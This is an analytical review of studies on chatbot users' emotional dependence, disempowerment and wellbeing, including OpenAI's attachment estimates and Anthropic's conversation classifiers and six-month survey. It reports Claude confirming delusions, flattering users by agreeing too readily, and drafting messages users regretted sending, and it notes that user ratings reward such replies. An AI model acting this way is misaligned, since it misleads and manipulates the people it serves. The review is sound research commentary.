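Part of the link may exist because people who socialise less turn to ChatGPT more. Those who socialised less at the start went on to use it slightly more (r = −0.09). Fang and colleagues accounted for this by comparing people with similar starting levels of socialising, and longer use still predicted less socialising at the end. This makes it less likely that the heavy users were simply less sociable to begin with. However, the comparison doesn't account for events during the month. For example, someone who broke a leg in the second week would probably have seen fewer friends and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

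Fang said the researchers were wary of people concluding that more use would necessarily do harm, according to *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, a news report reproduced on the Media Lab's website.

A causal link is still plausible. Time spent with ChatGPT can replace time with other people, and someone who finds it comforting may return to it more often. In the trial, the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, which suggests that a warmer voice may lead some people to talk more. If talking more makes them dependent, the product's design contributes to that dependence. But the heaviest tenth was only about 98 people spread over nine conditions, so chance could easily have put one condition ahead.

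Participants who trusted ChatGPT more and found it more socially attractive also reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. The revised paper treats these findings as associations too. A person could become dependent because they trust ChatGPT, or come to trust it because they already rely on it.

Phang and colleagues thought the trial might understate emotional use. Participants were assigned a voice and often a topic, and people who become attached to a chatbot usually seek it out themselves. They also noted that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes in wellbeing.

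### OpenAI's estimate for all users

OpenAI published its first estimate for ChatGPT users as a whole in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, indicate "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is more than a million people a week.

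OpenAI looked for something much narrower than affective cues. It wrote a guide to separate healthy engagement from concerning use, such as an exclusive attachment to the model that damages someone's relationships, wellbeing or ability to meet obligations. A woman who tells ChatGPT about her day and then goes out with friends should not count, but one who cancels on her friends every week to keep talking to ChatGPT should. OpenAI can detect this only if she writes something that reveals it, such as mentioning the cancelled dinners.

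The estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI said in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, but the announcement did not include the rate of false alarms or of missed cases. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its definitions and methods improve.

The 0.15% figure is also for a single week. The yearly share is close to 0.15% if the same people show signs every week, but much higher if different people do each week. OpenAI could find out which is the case by following accounts over time, as it did with the power users of its voice mode.

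Most of the announcement's figures on emotional reliance measure ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut undesired replies by about 80% in recent use. In a separate test on difficult conversations, clinicians judged that the new model gave 42% fewer undesired replies than an older one, GPT-4o. A reply that encourages someone to call a friend is probably better than one that flatters them, but OpenAI did not report whether users who received such replies became less attached. It also said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model, but those tests examine replies too.

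### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's main study of emotional use, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), measured how often people have affective conversations, which Anthropic defines as personal exchanges with Claude driven by an emotional or psychological need. These include relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay.

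According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), the company sampled 4,459,238 conversations from two weeks in April 2025. It removed requests for content, such as blog posts and short stories, and used Claude to sort the rest. This left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the sample. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, so these shares may be much higher on apps built for companionship.

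Three people checked Claude's sorting of 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. Claude and the raters agreed on the type 84.3% of the time. Some disagreements could have been over whether a chat about a difficult boss was coaching or interpersonal advice, which would not affect the 2.9% total. Others could have been over whether a chat was affective at all. Because the total is so small, even a few such mistakes per hundred conversations would change it a lot.

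The definition also excludes some emotional conversations. In a separate sample, Anthropic asked Claude whether each conversation was emotionally significant to the user. About 14% of the significant ones fell outside every affective category. These often involved medical questions, dreams or poetry. If a frightened man asks what a lump in his neck might be, most people would call the conversation emotional, but Anthropic deliberately treats his question as a search for information.

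Anthropic also checked whether users sounded happier by the end of a conversation. In conversations with at least six user messages, Claude rated the tone of the first three and the last three on a five-point scale. The average rating rose slightly in coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were rare.

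Claude rates tone reasonably well. It matched the correct label for 92.4% of a sample of film reviews, which were either positive or negative. On tweets, which could also be neutral, it matched 67.6%, compared with 73.4% for the best system Anthropic cited. But a person's tone can improve without the person being better off. Anthropic told Claude to ignore the subject of the conversation, and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a statement to rate as positive. People also tend to start with their problem and use calmer language when they turn to solutions, which would raise the score even if the conversation did not help.

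Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring". That is fair for single conversations, but it is not evidence about dependence. If a man felt calmer after talking to Claude every night but could no longer sleep without doing so, his conversations would still count as positive. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet studied whether positive conversations might lead to emotional dependence.

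Anthropic also did not examine extreme patterns of use, or whether Claude reinforces delusions or conspiracy theories. In OpenAI's data, emotional use was concentrated in a small number of heavy users, whom a study of typical use is likely to miss. Anthropic found that no type of affective conversation averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in its sample, so a few heavy users did not drive the results. This reveals little about how many heavy users there are, because a random sample may include only one of the fifty conversations a person had that fortnight. Anthropic acknowledged that the figure does not rule out such users.

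Two of the study's other findings are more relevant to dependence. First, Claude objected to or refused something in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, and Anthropic acknowledged that people might get used to a level of support that human relationships rarely provide. Second, longer counselling and coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, even though the person had not come for that. If this happened to the same person week after week, it could be an early stage of dependence, but the study did not follow individual users.

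### Newer figures on personal advice

OpenAI's most recent figure is that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. The figure comes from an internal document that an OpenAI employee gave The New York Times, as Faisal (2026) reported in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. OpenAI's researchers also warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions.

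This looks like a big increase from the company's earlier figures. OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use, *How people are using ChatGPT*, in September 2025. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that only 1.9% of messages in the study were about relationships and personal reflection.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share |
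|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Conversations with an emotional purpose | 2.9% of conversations |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.03% of messages |
| OpenAI internal document, reported November 2026 | Requests for life advice | About 15% of conversations |

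People may well ask ChatGPT for more personal advice than they did in 2025, but we can't tell from these figures how much more. Life advice is a broader category than relationships and personal reflection, since it can include advice on whether to change jobs or move house. Counting messages also gives different results from counting conversations. If one conversation has forty messages about a coding problem and another has two about a quarrel with a sister, the quarrel accounts for half of the conversations but less than 5% of the messages.

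Asking for advice is not a sign of dependence either. The person who quarrelled with her sister may follow ChatGPT's suggestion, make up with her and not need to ask again.

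## How often do users hand their judgement over to an assistant?

Severe cases appear to be rare. Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 with Claude could seriously distort what the user believes, for example because Claude confirms a delusion. Severe cases of people handing over their moral judgements or decisions are even rarer.

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran classifiers over 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic and two at the University of Toronto.

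### What "disempowerment potential" means

Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered if they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses the example of someone going through a rough patch with a partner. Each kind of disempowerment could arise from her conversations with Claude:

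- Beliefs: she asks whether her partner is manipulating her, and Claude says yes after hearing only her side.
- Value judgements: Claude tells her that protecting herself matters more than talking to him, and she adopts that priority although it isn't hers.
- Actions: Claude drafts a confrontational message, and she sends it unchanged although she would never have written it herself.

The same conversations might do her no harm. Her partner may really be manipulating her, and the message may say what she has wanted to say for a year. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether she was harmed, because they had only the conversations, with no information about her partner, her values or what she did next. They therefore measured "disempowerment potential", which means that a conversation makes disempowerment possible, whether or not it happens. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who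 controls the prescriptions and shapes how patients understand their illness. The potential is there even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interests.

The ratings depend on what users do as well as on Claude's replies, so the rates don't measure only how badly Claude behaves. Someone who asks Claude eight times whether to buy a Honda or a Toyota can get a mild rating for value judgements even if Claude responds well each time.

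### How the classifier graded conversations

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as ordinary coding help, and those where the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It was told to consider mainly how often a pattern occurred and how much was at stake, then adjust for how confident Claude sounded and whether the user pushed back.

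For beliefs, a case is mild if the assistant fails to correct a wrong statistic, moderate if it tells someone that a clicking television may well mean their neighbour is spying on them, and severe if it encourages someone over forty messages to believe that their husband is poisoning them.

To check these ratings, one person graded 50 English conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of potential and four for related risk factors. Claude matched 74% of the resulting 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%.

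That is good enough to show broad patterns, but less reassuring for severe cases, because severe is only one level above moderate. Milder potential occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*. If Claude wrongly rated just 4% of those as severe, the mistakes alone would produce a severe rate of 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 1,750. The published accuracy figures combine all four levels, so they don't show how often the human grader agreed that a conversation was severe.

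Other errors lower the rates. In a separate test, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### How common the severe cases were

Sharma and colleagues expected the four risk factors, which they call "amplifying factors", to make disempowerment more likely. Two of them correspond roughly to dependence and emotional dependence. The Decoder reported the rates of severe cases for all seven scales.

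| What the classifier looked for | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms delusions or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |
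| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or an unsafe situation | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of self is bound up with Claude, or they treat it as a romantic partner | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence | The user cannot function without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user treats Claude as a master, parent or god | 1 in 3,900 |

The classifier rated dependence mainly by what happens when Claude is unavailable. Long conversations and frequent use did not count as dependence by themselves. In one group of severe cases, users asked whether to shower or eat first, and became distressed about message limits. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support had collapsed, but most users still had some help from other people.

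Anthropic's rate, like OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show heightened attachment, includes only cases where the signs appeared in the conversation. The two rates can't be compared directly because OpenAI counted people and Anthropic counted conversations.

Some of the labels were wrong. Authority projection means placing Claude above oneself, but in the second most common pattern among 539 conversations with this label, users made Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant.

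Disempowerment potential tended to occur together with the factors, and was usually more common when they were more severe. This is partly because the definitions overlap. For example, a user who writes "I trust your judgment more than mine" gives evidence of both authority projection and distorted value judgements.

### Personal topics and technical work

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of disempowerment potential, at about 8%. Those about society and culture and those about health and wellness were each at about 5%. Software development made up roughly 40% of all conversations, but its rate was below 1%. These rates include moderate as well as severe ratings, so they are much higher than those in the table.

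In personal conversations, Claude agreed too readily with users more often than it invented facts. Potentially distorted beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. For example, some users asked Claude to interpret glances, emoji and the timing of text messages, and Claude assured them that the other person was in love with them.

Technical work scores low partly because of the definitions. The classifier's instructions treat writing code for someone as harmless, since it seldom involves the person's values. Handing in a science paper written by Claude is also rated "none" for distorted actions, while doing the same in an ethics class is rated "mild".

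Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded this kind of reliance. They count losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. This definition is reasonable, but it means the study provides almost no evidence about deskilling or impaired skill formation.

People can also hand over their judgement in technical work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with the coding agent Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they should have matched a random choice about half the time at most. Because the favoured option was chosen at random, the experiment provides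 causal evidence that the agent influenced the analysts' decisions, unlike the study of conversations, which was not causal.

The analysts weren't necessarily wrong to follow the agent, because such decisions often have several reasonable answers. But they may have thought they were making the decisions themselves.

### Users who acted and regretted it

Claude checked conversations with at least moderate potential for explicit signs that the potential had become real, and found them in a small number. For an action to count, the user had to say both that they had taken it because of Claude and that they regretted it or felt it did not reflect their own judgement. Regret about relying on Claude too much also counted.

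Claude found such signs involving actions in 0.018% of all conversations, or about 270. Many of these users had used Claude's drafts or coaching to message partners, family members or people they were dating. Some said afterwards that the words did not sound like them, or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The consequences included arguments, rejection and damaged relationships.

Signs that users had adopted false beliefs were more common, appearing in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. Some users came to believe that people were conspiring against them, then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of these users expressed no regret and kept their beliefs. Claude found no cases in which users later disowned a value judgement they had taken from it.

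Phrases such as "it wasn't me" in the published descriptions may not be users' exact words, because the model that wrote the descriptions was instructed not to quote people verbatim.

Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude. That is plausible, but it assumes these classifiers raise few false alarms, and they were checked on only a handful of real examples. Sharma and colleagues argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged far more conversations. But real cases are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms could account for many of the few hundred flagged.

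### Why users liked these conversations

Users can rate Claude's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 conversations with such ratings, about 80% of which were positive. The positive share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment. This matters because companies use people's ratings to train models.

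Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it received much lower ratings. Low ratings are almost guaranteed in this group because the classifier generally required regret before including a conversation. People who acted on Claude's advice and were happy with the result are not in the group. The ratings therefore don't establish the reversal The Decoder described, in which users rated Claude well at first and badly once they had acted on its advice.

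People who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, which suggests that they had not noticed anything wrong.

Users may have liked being agreed with, or something else about the conversation, such as Claude's patience. Each rating covered the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

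### Did the problem grow during 2025?

Among conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential became more common between October 2024 and November 2025. Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations long enough to study a full year, but it keeps rated ones for longer. Sharma and colleagues therefore sampled about 43,000 rated conversations from each month, except the last, which had a smaller sample.

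The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of vulnerability increased more than any other risk factor, and by November 2025 about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability.

Sharma and colleagues considered several explanations:

- People rated more conversations about personal topics and fewer about software. This explains part of the rise at most, because disempowerment potential also became more common within the six riskiest topics.
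- Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 around the time the rise accelerated. But the rates kept climbing gradually for months, so the releases alone can't fully explain it.
- Users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems or asking it for advice.
- Different people may have started giving ratings, or people may have started rating different conversations.

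The last explanation could account for a rise even if nothing else had changed. Suppose that 100 rated conversations include 30 complaints about broken code and 3 conversations with disempowerment potential. If a better model eliminates the 30 complaints, those 3 conversations are now out of 70, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 3% to 4.3%. Positive ratings increased from about 76% in October 2024 to about 84% a year later, which fits this explanation but would also fit a model that had become better at telling people what they wanted to hear.

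Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes and think several probably contributed. The rise is a good reason to keep measuring, but it does not show that Claude became more harmful or that its users as a whole became more dependent.

### Does the study understate harm or exaggerate it?

Like Anthropic's study of emotional conversations, this one did not follow individual users, so it could miss harm that builds up slowly. A woman might ask Claude about one small decision every evening for a year and stop making decisions herself by the end, though no single conversation would look severe. The rates are also per conversation, so someone who talks to Claude every day has many chances for a harmful one.

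Harm can build up outside the conversations too. If a man leaves his wife because Claude convinced him she was lying, he lives with the consequences even if he never asks Claude about her again. For these reasons, the low rates are weak evidence that few people come to harm. Anthropic wrote in its summary that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful "in the vast majority of cases", but the study did not measure how often Claude helped.

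On the other hand, the study may count help that people wanted as potential harm. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that adults sometimes choose to defer to others and that this isn't necessarily a problem. But when someone asks for a decision, a classifier usually can't tell from the request whether they have good reasons for asking. In one group of conversations rated moderate for distorted actions, people asked for complete news articles for online platforms, with instructions to evade AI detection. Readers of the articles might object, but the users seem to have got what they wanted.

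The difference between a disempowering reply and an acceptable one can be small. In one invented conversation from a separate experiment, the parent of a three-year-old asks whether to give in to a tantrum about the television. Both sample replies advise keeping it off. Sharma and colleagues present the first as disempowering because it gives direct orders, and the second as acceptable because it adds that the parent knows the child best. A parent dealing with a tantrum may well prefer the first reply.

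This objection is strongest for actions and everyday advice, where people often have good reasons to let someone else decide. It is much weaker for severely distorted beliefs, because a man who asks Claude to confirm that intelligence agencies are stalking him may be pleased when it does, but he is worse off if he believes it.

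## What did Anthropic's six-month study of Claude users find?

For *Wellbeing and AI use*, Anthropic surveyed the same Claude users in March and September 2026, so it could track changes over time that its studies of separate conversations could not show. Over the six months, users' average rating of their own capability fell slightly, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and it fell most among people aged 18 to 24. People who felt in control of their AI use tended to report higher wellbeing, but how much they used Claude was hardly related to their wellbeing. The study can't show whether AI caused any of this, because Anthropic did not test anyone's skills or survey people who don't use Claude.

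### How the study worked

In March, 2,192 Claude users filled in a questionnaire about their wellbeing and their use of AI, and 624 of them filled it in again six months later. An AI also interviewed participants, 535 about their abilities and 578 about their relationships. Anthropic then linked people's answers to their usage data. *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that the usage data covered 28 days.

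Anthropic drew on self-determination theory, which psychologists have used since the 1980s. The theory holds that people do well when they feel competent, close to others and free to make their own choices. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a long summary in Chinese, describes the four measures of wellbeing:

- Life satisfaction: how well life is going overall.
- Capability: whether people can take on bigger challenges than a year ago, are building new knowledge and skills, trust the quality of their work and work well with others.
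- Self-knowledge: whether people know what they think about important matters and why, and rely on their own judgement when they make decisions.
- Relationships: how connected people feel to others.

A fifth measure, intentionality, covers whether people feel that they choose and control their use of AI. For example, opening Claude to check a clause in a lease is intentional, but opening it at every red light without a question in mind is not.

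In March, 86% of participants said that using AI was a considered choice, and 76% said they could control how often and how much they used it. But 38% said they sometimes used it out of habit rather than need.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they could easily go a day without AI if they wanted to. The other 31% are not necessarily dependent. A programmer whose employer expects her to use Claude Code may find it hard to avoid at work but not miss it on her days off.

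| Measure | Rated positively in March | Change by September | Correlation with intentionality in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 70% | Not significant | 0.17 |
| Capability | 92% | Fell by 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Self-knowledge | 85% | Not significant | 0.36 |
| Relationships | 60% | Not significant | 0.29 |

The life satisfaction figure is close to the World Values Survey's figures for the US and the world. That is only mildly reassuring. If Claude users are richer than average, for example, they would probably be more satisfied than average without AI, so AI could have done them some harm even though their score matches the public's.

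### How large was the fall in capability?

A fall of 0.09 on a five-point scale is small. If the capability score is a plain average of the answers to the four statements above, the fall is equivalent to a little over a third of people lowering one answer by one step, say from "strongly agree" to "agree", with all other answers unchanged.

The fall was statistically significant, but Anthropic looked at four measures. If nothing had really changed and Anthropic used the usual threshold of 0.05 for each, at least one measure would still have up to about a 19% chance of appearing to change.

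The differences between age groups make chance a less likely explanation. Capability fell by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24, three times the overall fall. 凤凰网 reports that ratings also fell among those aged 25 to 34, barely changed among those aged 35 to 54, and rose slightly among those 55 and over. It applies these figures to the single statement about building new skills, while 虎嗅网 applies the 0.27 to the whole capability score. 虎嗅网's reading fits better, because 0.27 is three times the overall fall in the capability score (0.09), but not three times the fall on that statement (0.12).

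The result for the youngest group comes from only part of the 624 people. If a tenth of them were under 25, for example, the group would have about 62 people, and a few who had a miserable start to the university year could noticeably change its average.

### Possible reasons for the fall

Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall. According to 凤凰网, people who used Claude more in September than in March rated their capability slightly higher. This counts against the idea that people feel less capable the more they use Claude.

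The study doesn't rule out harm from AI, though. Suppose a woman used Claude for an hour a day in March and still did in September. After six months of letting Claude write her reports, she may be less sure that she can write one herself. She may also have started using ChatGPT at work, which Anthropic can't see. If she had spent the hour asking Claude to explain statistics instead, Anthropic would have logged the same number of minutes, but the effect on her confidence might have been quite different.

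Anthropic suggests that people may have felt they were improving more slowly, rather than getting worse. Agreement fell most, by 0.12, for the statement about building new knowledge and skills. The statement about taking on bigger challenges than a year ago is also about progress. An accountant who learned a lot in 2025 and then levelled off could agree less with both statements without having forgotten anything.

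This is probably part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. If the score is a plain average of the four statements, a fall of 0.09 means the four changes add up to a fall of about 0.36. The two statements about progress can account for at most 0.24 of that, since neither fell by more than 0.12. The rest would have to come from people's confidence in the quality of their work and in how well they work with others.

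The time of year may explain some of the fall in confidence. Many young people start a course or a job in September, and a top student in March may be the least experienced person in the office six months later. This fits the large fall among the youngest users better than the fall among people aged 25 to 34, because fewer people in the older group are just starting out. Anthropic could test the idea by comparing young people who had recently started something new with those who hadn't, or by repeating the survey in March to see whether confidence recovers.

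Anthropic also found that people who had handed a skill over to AI, or said that one had declined, did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than other people did. Anthropic suggests that some people have begun to count the AI's abilities as their own. For example, someone who has become worse at writing code by hand, but still delivers the same programs with Claude's help, may feel as capable as ever.

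That would tend to keep the ratings up, so it can't explain why they fell. If it is true, people's unaided abilities may have declined by more than their ratings suggest. But the man may not be confused. None of the four statements asks what he can do without AI, so he can honestly report that his work is good. Only about 80 of the 535 people interviewed about their abilities reported a decline, so Anthropic could also have missed a modest difference in their ratings.

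### What people reported about their skills

In the interviews about abilities, 80% of people said they had improved an existing skill or gained a new one, 29% said they had handed a skill over to AI, and 15% said a skill had declined. These groups overlap because people could describe more than one change. Of the 1,221 changes they described, 66% were improvements or new skills and 9% were declines.

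The 15% is nearly twice the share in Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 users, where about 8% reported first-hand evidence of atrophy. People may report more declines when the conversation is about their skills, which it wasn't in the larger study. The two groups of users may also differ.

Writing code line by line accounted for 19% of the declines, independent thinking for 16% and drafting text for 11%, according to 凤凰网. Of the people who brought up close reading and memory, more than half said theirs had got worse. Few people mention their memory unless they have noticed a problem with it, so this does not mean that half of Claude users are becoming forgetful.

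Among people aged 18 to 24, 25% reported that a skill had declined, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. Older people may have practised their skills for so long that a year of using AI makes little difference. They may also be less inclined to blame AI. When Claude rated attitudes in the interviews, it classed 89% of those aged 55 and over as positive about AI, compared with 75% of those aged 18 to 24. Some young people may also be describing impaired skill formation. For example, a student who says her essay writing has declined may never have learned to write a long essay on her own.

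The same skill could change in opposite directions for different people. Across 125 descriptions of writing code line by line, the skill was new in 31%, handed over to AI in 32% and declining in 17%. Anthropic thinks the direction depends on how skilled people were at the start. A hairdresser who uses Claude to build a booking app has begun to program, while an experienced engineer may not have written a loop by hand for months, so an average over both would show little change.

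However, it is not clear how much the hairdresser has learned. Anthropic judged that 69% of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI, compared with 39% of those of improvements to existing skills. About half of the new skills were in programming and software, and building complete apps and automating tasks made up 35% of them. Some people counted getting better results from AI as a new skill.

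The hairdresser has gained something useful, but only for as long as she has Claude. Without it, she might be unable to fix her app. This is not deskilling, because she could not have built the app before, and it is impaired skill formation only if she would otherwise have learned to program, which seems unlikely. Because the 80% who reported better or new skills includes gains like hers, it is a poor guide to what people can do alone. In another breakdown of the same interviews, only 17% had learned a skill from AI that was truly their own, while 16% worked faster with no change in skill and 13% felt less able or dependent on AI.

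### Does using AI on purpose make people better off?

Intentionality was associated with all four measures of wellbeing. The strongest correlation was with self-knowledge (0.36), which shares about 13% of its variation with intentionality. Life satisfaction shares about 3%. These are associations, but the headline of Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) presented them as an influence on wellbeing.

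Wellbeing could just as well affect how people use AI. Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use Claude. Someone who feels cut off from others may ask Claude a question they would otherwise have asked a friend. In either case, using AI more deliberately might not change how people feel about themselves or their friends.

Part of the association with self-knowledge probably comes from the questions themselves. One set is about whether people choose deliberately when to use AI, and the other about whether they rely on their own judgement to make decisions. People who think of themselves as decisive will tend to agree with both.

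Some people also give high ratings to everything. When Anthropic accounted for this, the associations with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but those with capability and life satisfaction weakened.

Age may also help explain the link between intentionality and wellbeing. Average intentionality was 3.54 among people aged 18 to 24 and 4.50 among those aged 65 and over. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports that the youngest group also had the lowest scores on all four measures of wellbeing. If people become more settled as they get older, both their wellbeing and their control over AI could improve without either affecting the other. Anthropic thinks older people may have established ways of working that they can fit AI into, and studies in some Western countries have found that older people are less prone to habitual or problematic smartphone use.

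On the other hand, the questionnaire was imprecise, which tends to make associations look weaker than they are. A statistic called Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer questions that are meant to measure the same thing, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's measures scored between 0.60 and 0.69, which is moderate. To estimate the correlation without this noise, researchers divide the observed one by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together. If both were 0.65, the result for self-knowledge would be:

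0.36 ÷ √(0.65 × 0.65) ≈ 0.55

So the underlying association could be a good deal stronger than the published one. The correction does nothing to settle what causes it.

The average intentionality score did not change significantly between March and September, but people agreed significantly less with two of its statements: that they could control how often and how much they used AI, and that using it was a considered choice. This may be the study's most relevant result for dependence, because people who become addicted to something lose control over it. But employers can also reduce people's control over their AI use. If a company tells its staff in June to use AI for every report, they have less choice in September, whether or not they have developed a habit.

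Anthropic also looked at whether people felt that AI extended their abilities ("augmentation") or accepted it reluctantly ("resignation"). One person missed writing code by hand but felt there was no going back. Augmentation was associated with slightly higher reported wellbeing, and resignation with lower wellbeing. According to 凤凰网, the most resigned people scored almost one point lower on life satisfaction and 1.05 points lower on relationships. Those gaps are large, but they apply to the extreme of the scale, and someone who is unhappy at work may sound resigned about most things, including AI.

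### How much people used Claude, and for what

On Claude.ai, people's wellbeing had almost no association with their minutes of use, active days, number of conversations or how long they had been using Claude. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not have significantly lower wellbeing either. But these groups would contain only about 110 and 22 people if drawn from the whole March sample, so Anthropic could have missed a sizeable difference.

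Anthropic's result looks different from that of the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial, in which the heaviest users reported more emotional dependence and socialised less, but the two studies measured different things. Someone can be satisfied with their life and still be distressed whenever Claude is unavailable, and Anthropic's four measures would record only the satisfaction.

People who used Claude Code more tended to be slightly more satisfied with their lives, and those who spent longer on it rated their capability slightly higher. Income could explain some of this, because people with well-paid technical jobs may have more reason to use Claude Code and more money to enjoy life.

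People who rated their own capability highly used Claude more for work. They were also more likely to hand it whole tasks than to work through them with it. If delegating work made people feel less capable, we might expect the opposite. But confident people may delegate more because they know how to check the result, or because they take on bigger projects. Feeling capable also doesn't show that someone is learning. In the Trio trial, developers who handed over the coding scored poorly on the quiz afterwards.

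Men who used Claude for emotional support in a larger share of their conversations tended to rate their own capability lower. Anthropic found no clear association among women, but the difference between men and women was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the sexes differ. The association among men also doesn't show that emotional support from Claude lowers confidence, because a man who has just lost his job may both feel less capable and want someone to talk to.

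The interviews about relationships contain some evidence of people replacing human contact with AI. Of the 578 people interviewed, 7% had begun turning to AI instead of other people for help, 4% had used AI in place of some emotional exchanges with other people, and 5% said AI had caused friction or distance in their relationships. Asking Claude about a spreadsheet instead of interrupting a colleague may do no harm, so the 4% figure is more relevant to emotional dependence. It amounts to about 23 people, who may still have friends to talk to.

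Of those interviewed, 48% said that AI had not changed their relationships. Others thought it had helped, including 10% who used it to work through emotions or understand someone else and 8% who used it to prepare for conversations.

### Who took part and who dropped out

Everyone in the study was using Claude when it began. Like Anthropic's earlier interviews, the study left out people who had already quit, which could make AI users look better off than they are. It also left out people who never started using AI. If Anthropic had surveyed that second group in the same two months and their confidence had fallen just as much, Claude would be an unlikely cause of the drop among its users.

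Only 28% of the March participants answered the September survey. The fall from 4.21 to 4.12 compares the same 624 people at both times, so it can't be simply the result of confident people dropping out. But the 1,568 people who dropped out may have changed by a different amount. If their ratings stayed the same, the average fall for the full group would be less than 0.03. If their ratings fell by 0.2, perhaps because people who felt worse were less willing to answer another survey, the average fall would be about 0.17.

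Anthropic also wrote its own questions instead of using established clinical scales. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, who criticised this choice and said it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures", meaning questionnaires that researchers have already checked for accuracy. He also questioned whether the results apply beyond the sample. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, was more favourable. He pointed out Anthropic's conflict of interest, but said the findings matched his own observation that what people do with AI matters more than how long they use it.

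Established questions would have made it easier to compare Claude users with other people, but measuring the users' skills would still have required testing them without AI in both March and September.

### Changes to Claude and further research

On 9 July 2026, between the two surveys, Anthropic announced a feature that lets people reflect on how they use Claude. The feature could help someone notice and change a habit, but it could also complicate the survey results. A participant who learned in July how often he opened Claude might have felt less in control by September even if his behaviour had stayed the same.

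Sycophantic replies, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, also became less common during the study. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained clearly sycophantic replies. Part of this gap arose because men and women had different kinds of conversations. Adjusting for conversation type reduced the per-user gap from 6.1 percentage points to 2.3. By September, the rates had fallen to 1% for women and 0.5% for men, which Anthropic attributes partly to its work on making its models less sycophantic. Wellbeing did not rise over the same period, but many other things could have affected it.

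In September, Anthropic also brought together specialists in psychology, product design, religion and philosophy to discuss what a healthy life with AI would look like, according to 凤凰网. Because of the results for people aged 18 to 24, the company plans to follow a wider group of young people, including some who don't use Claude.

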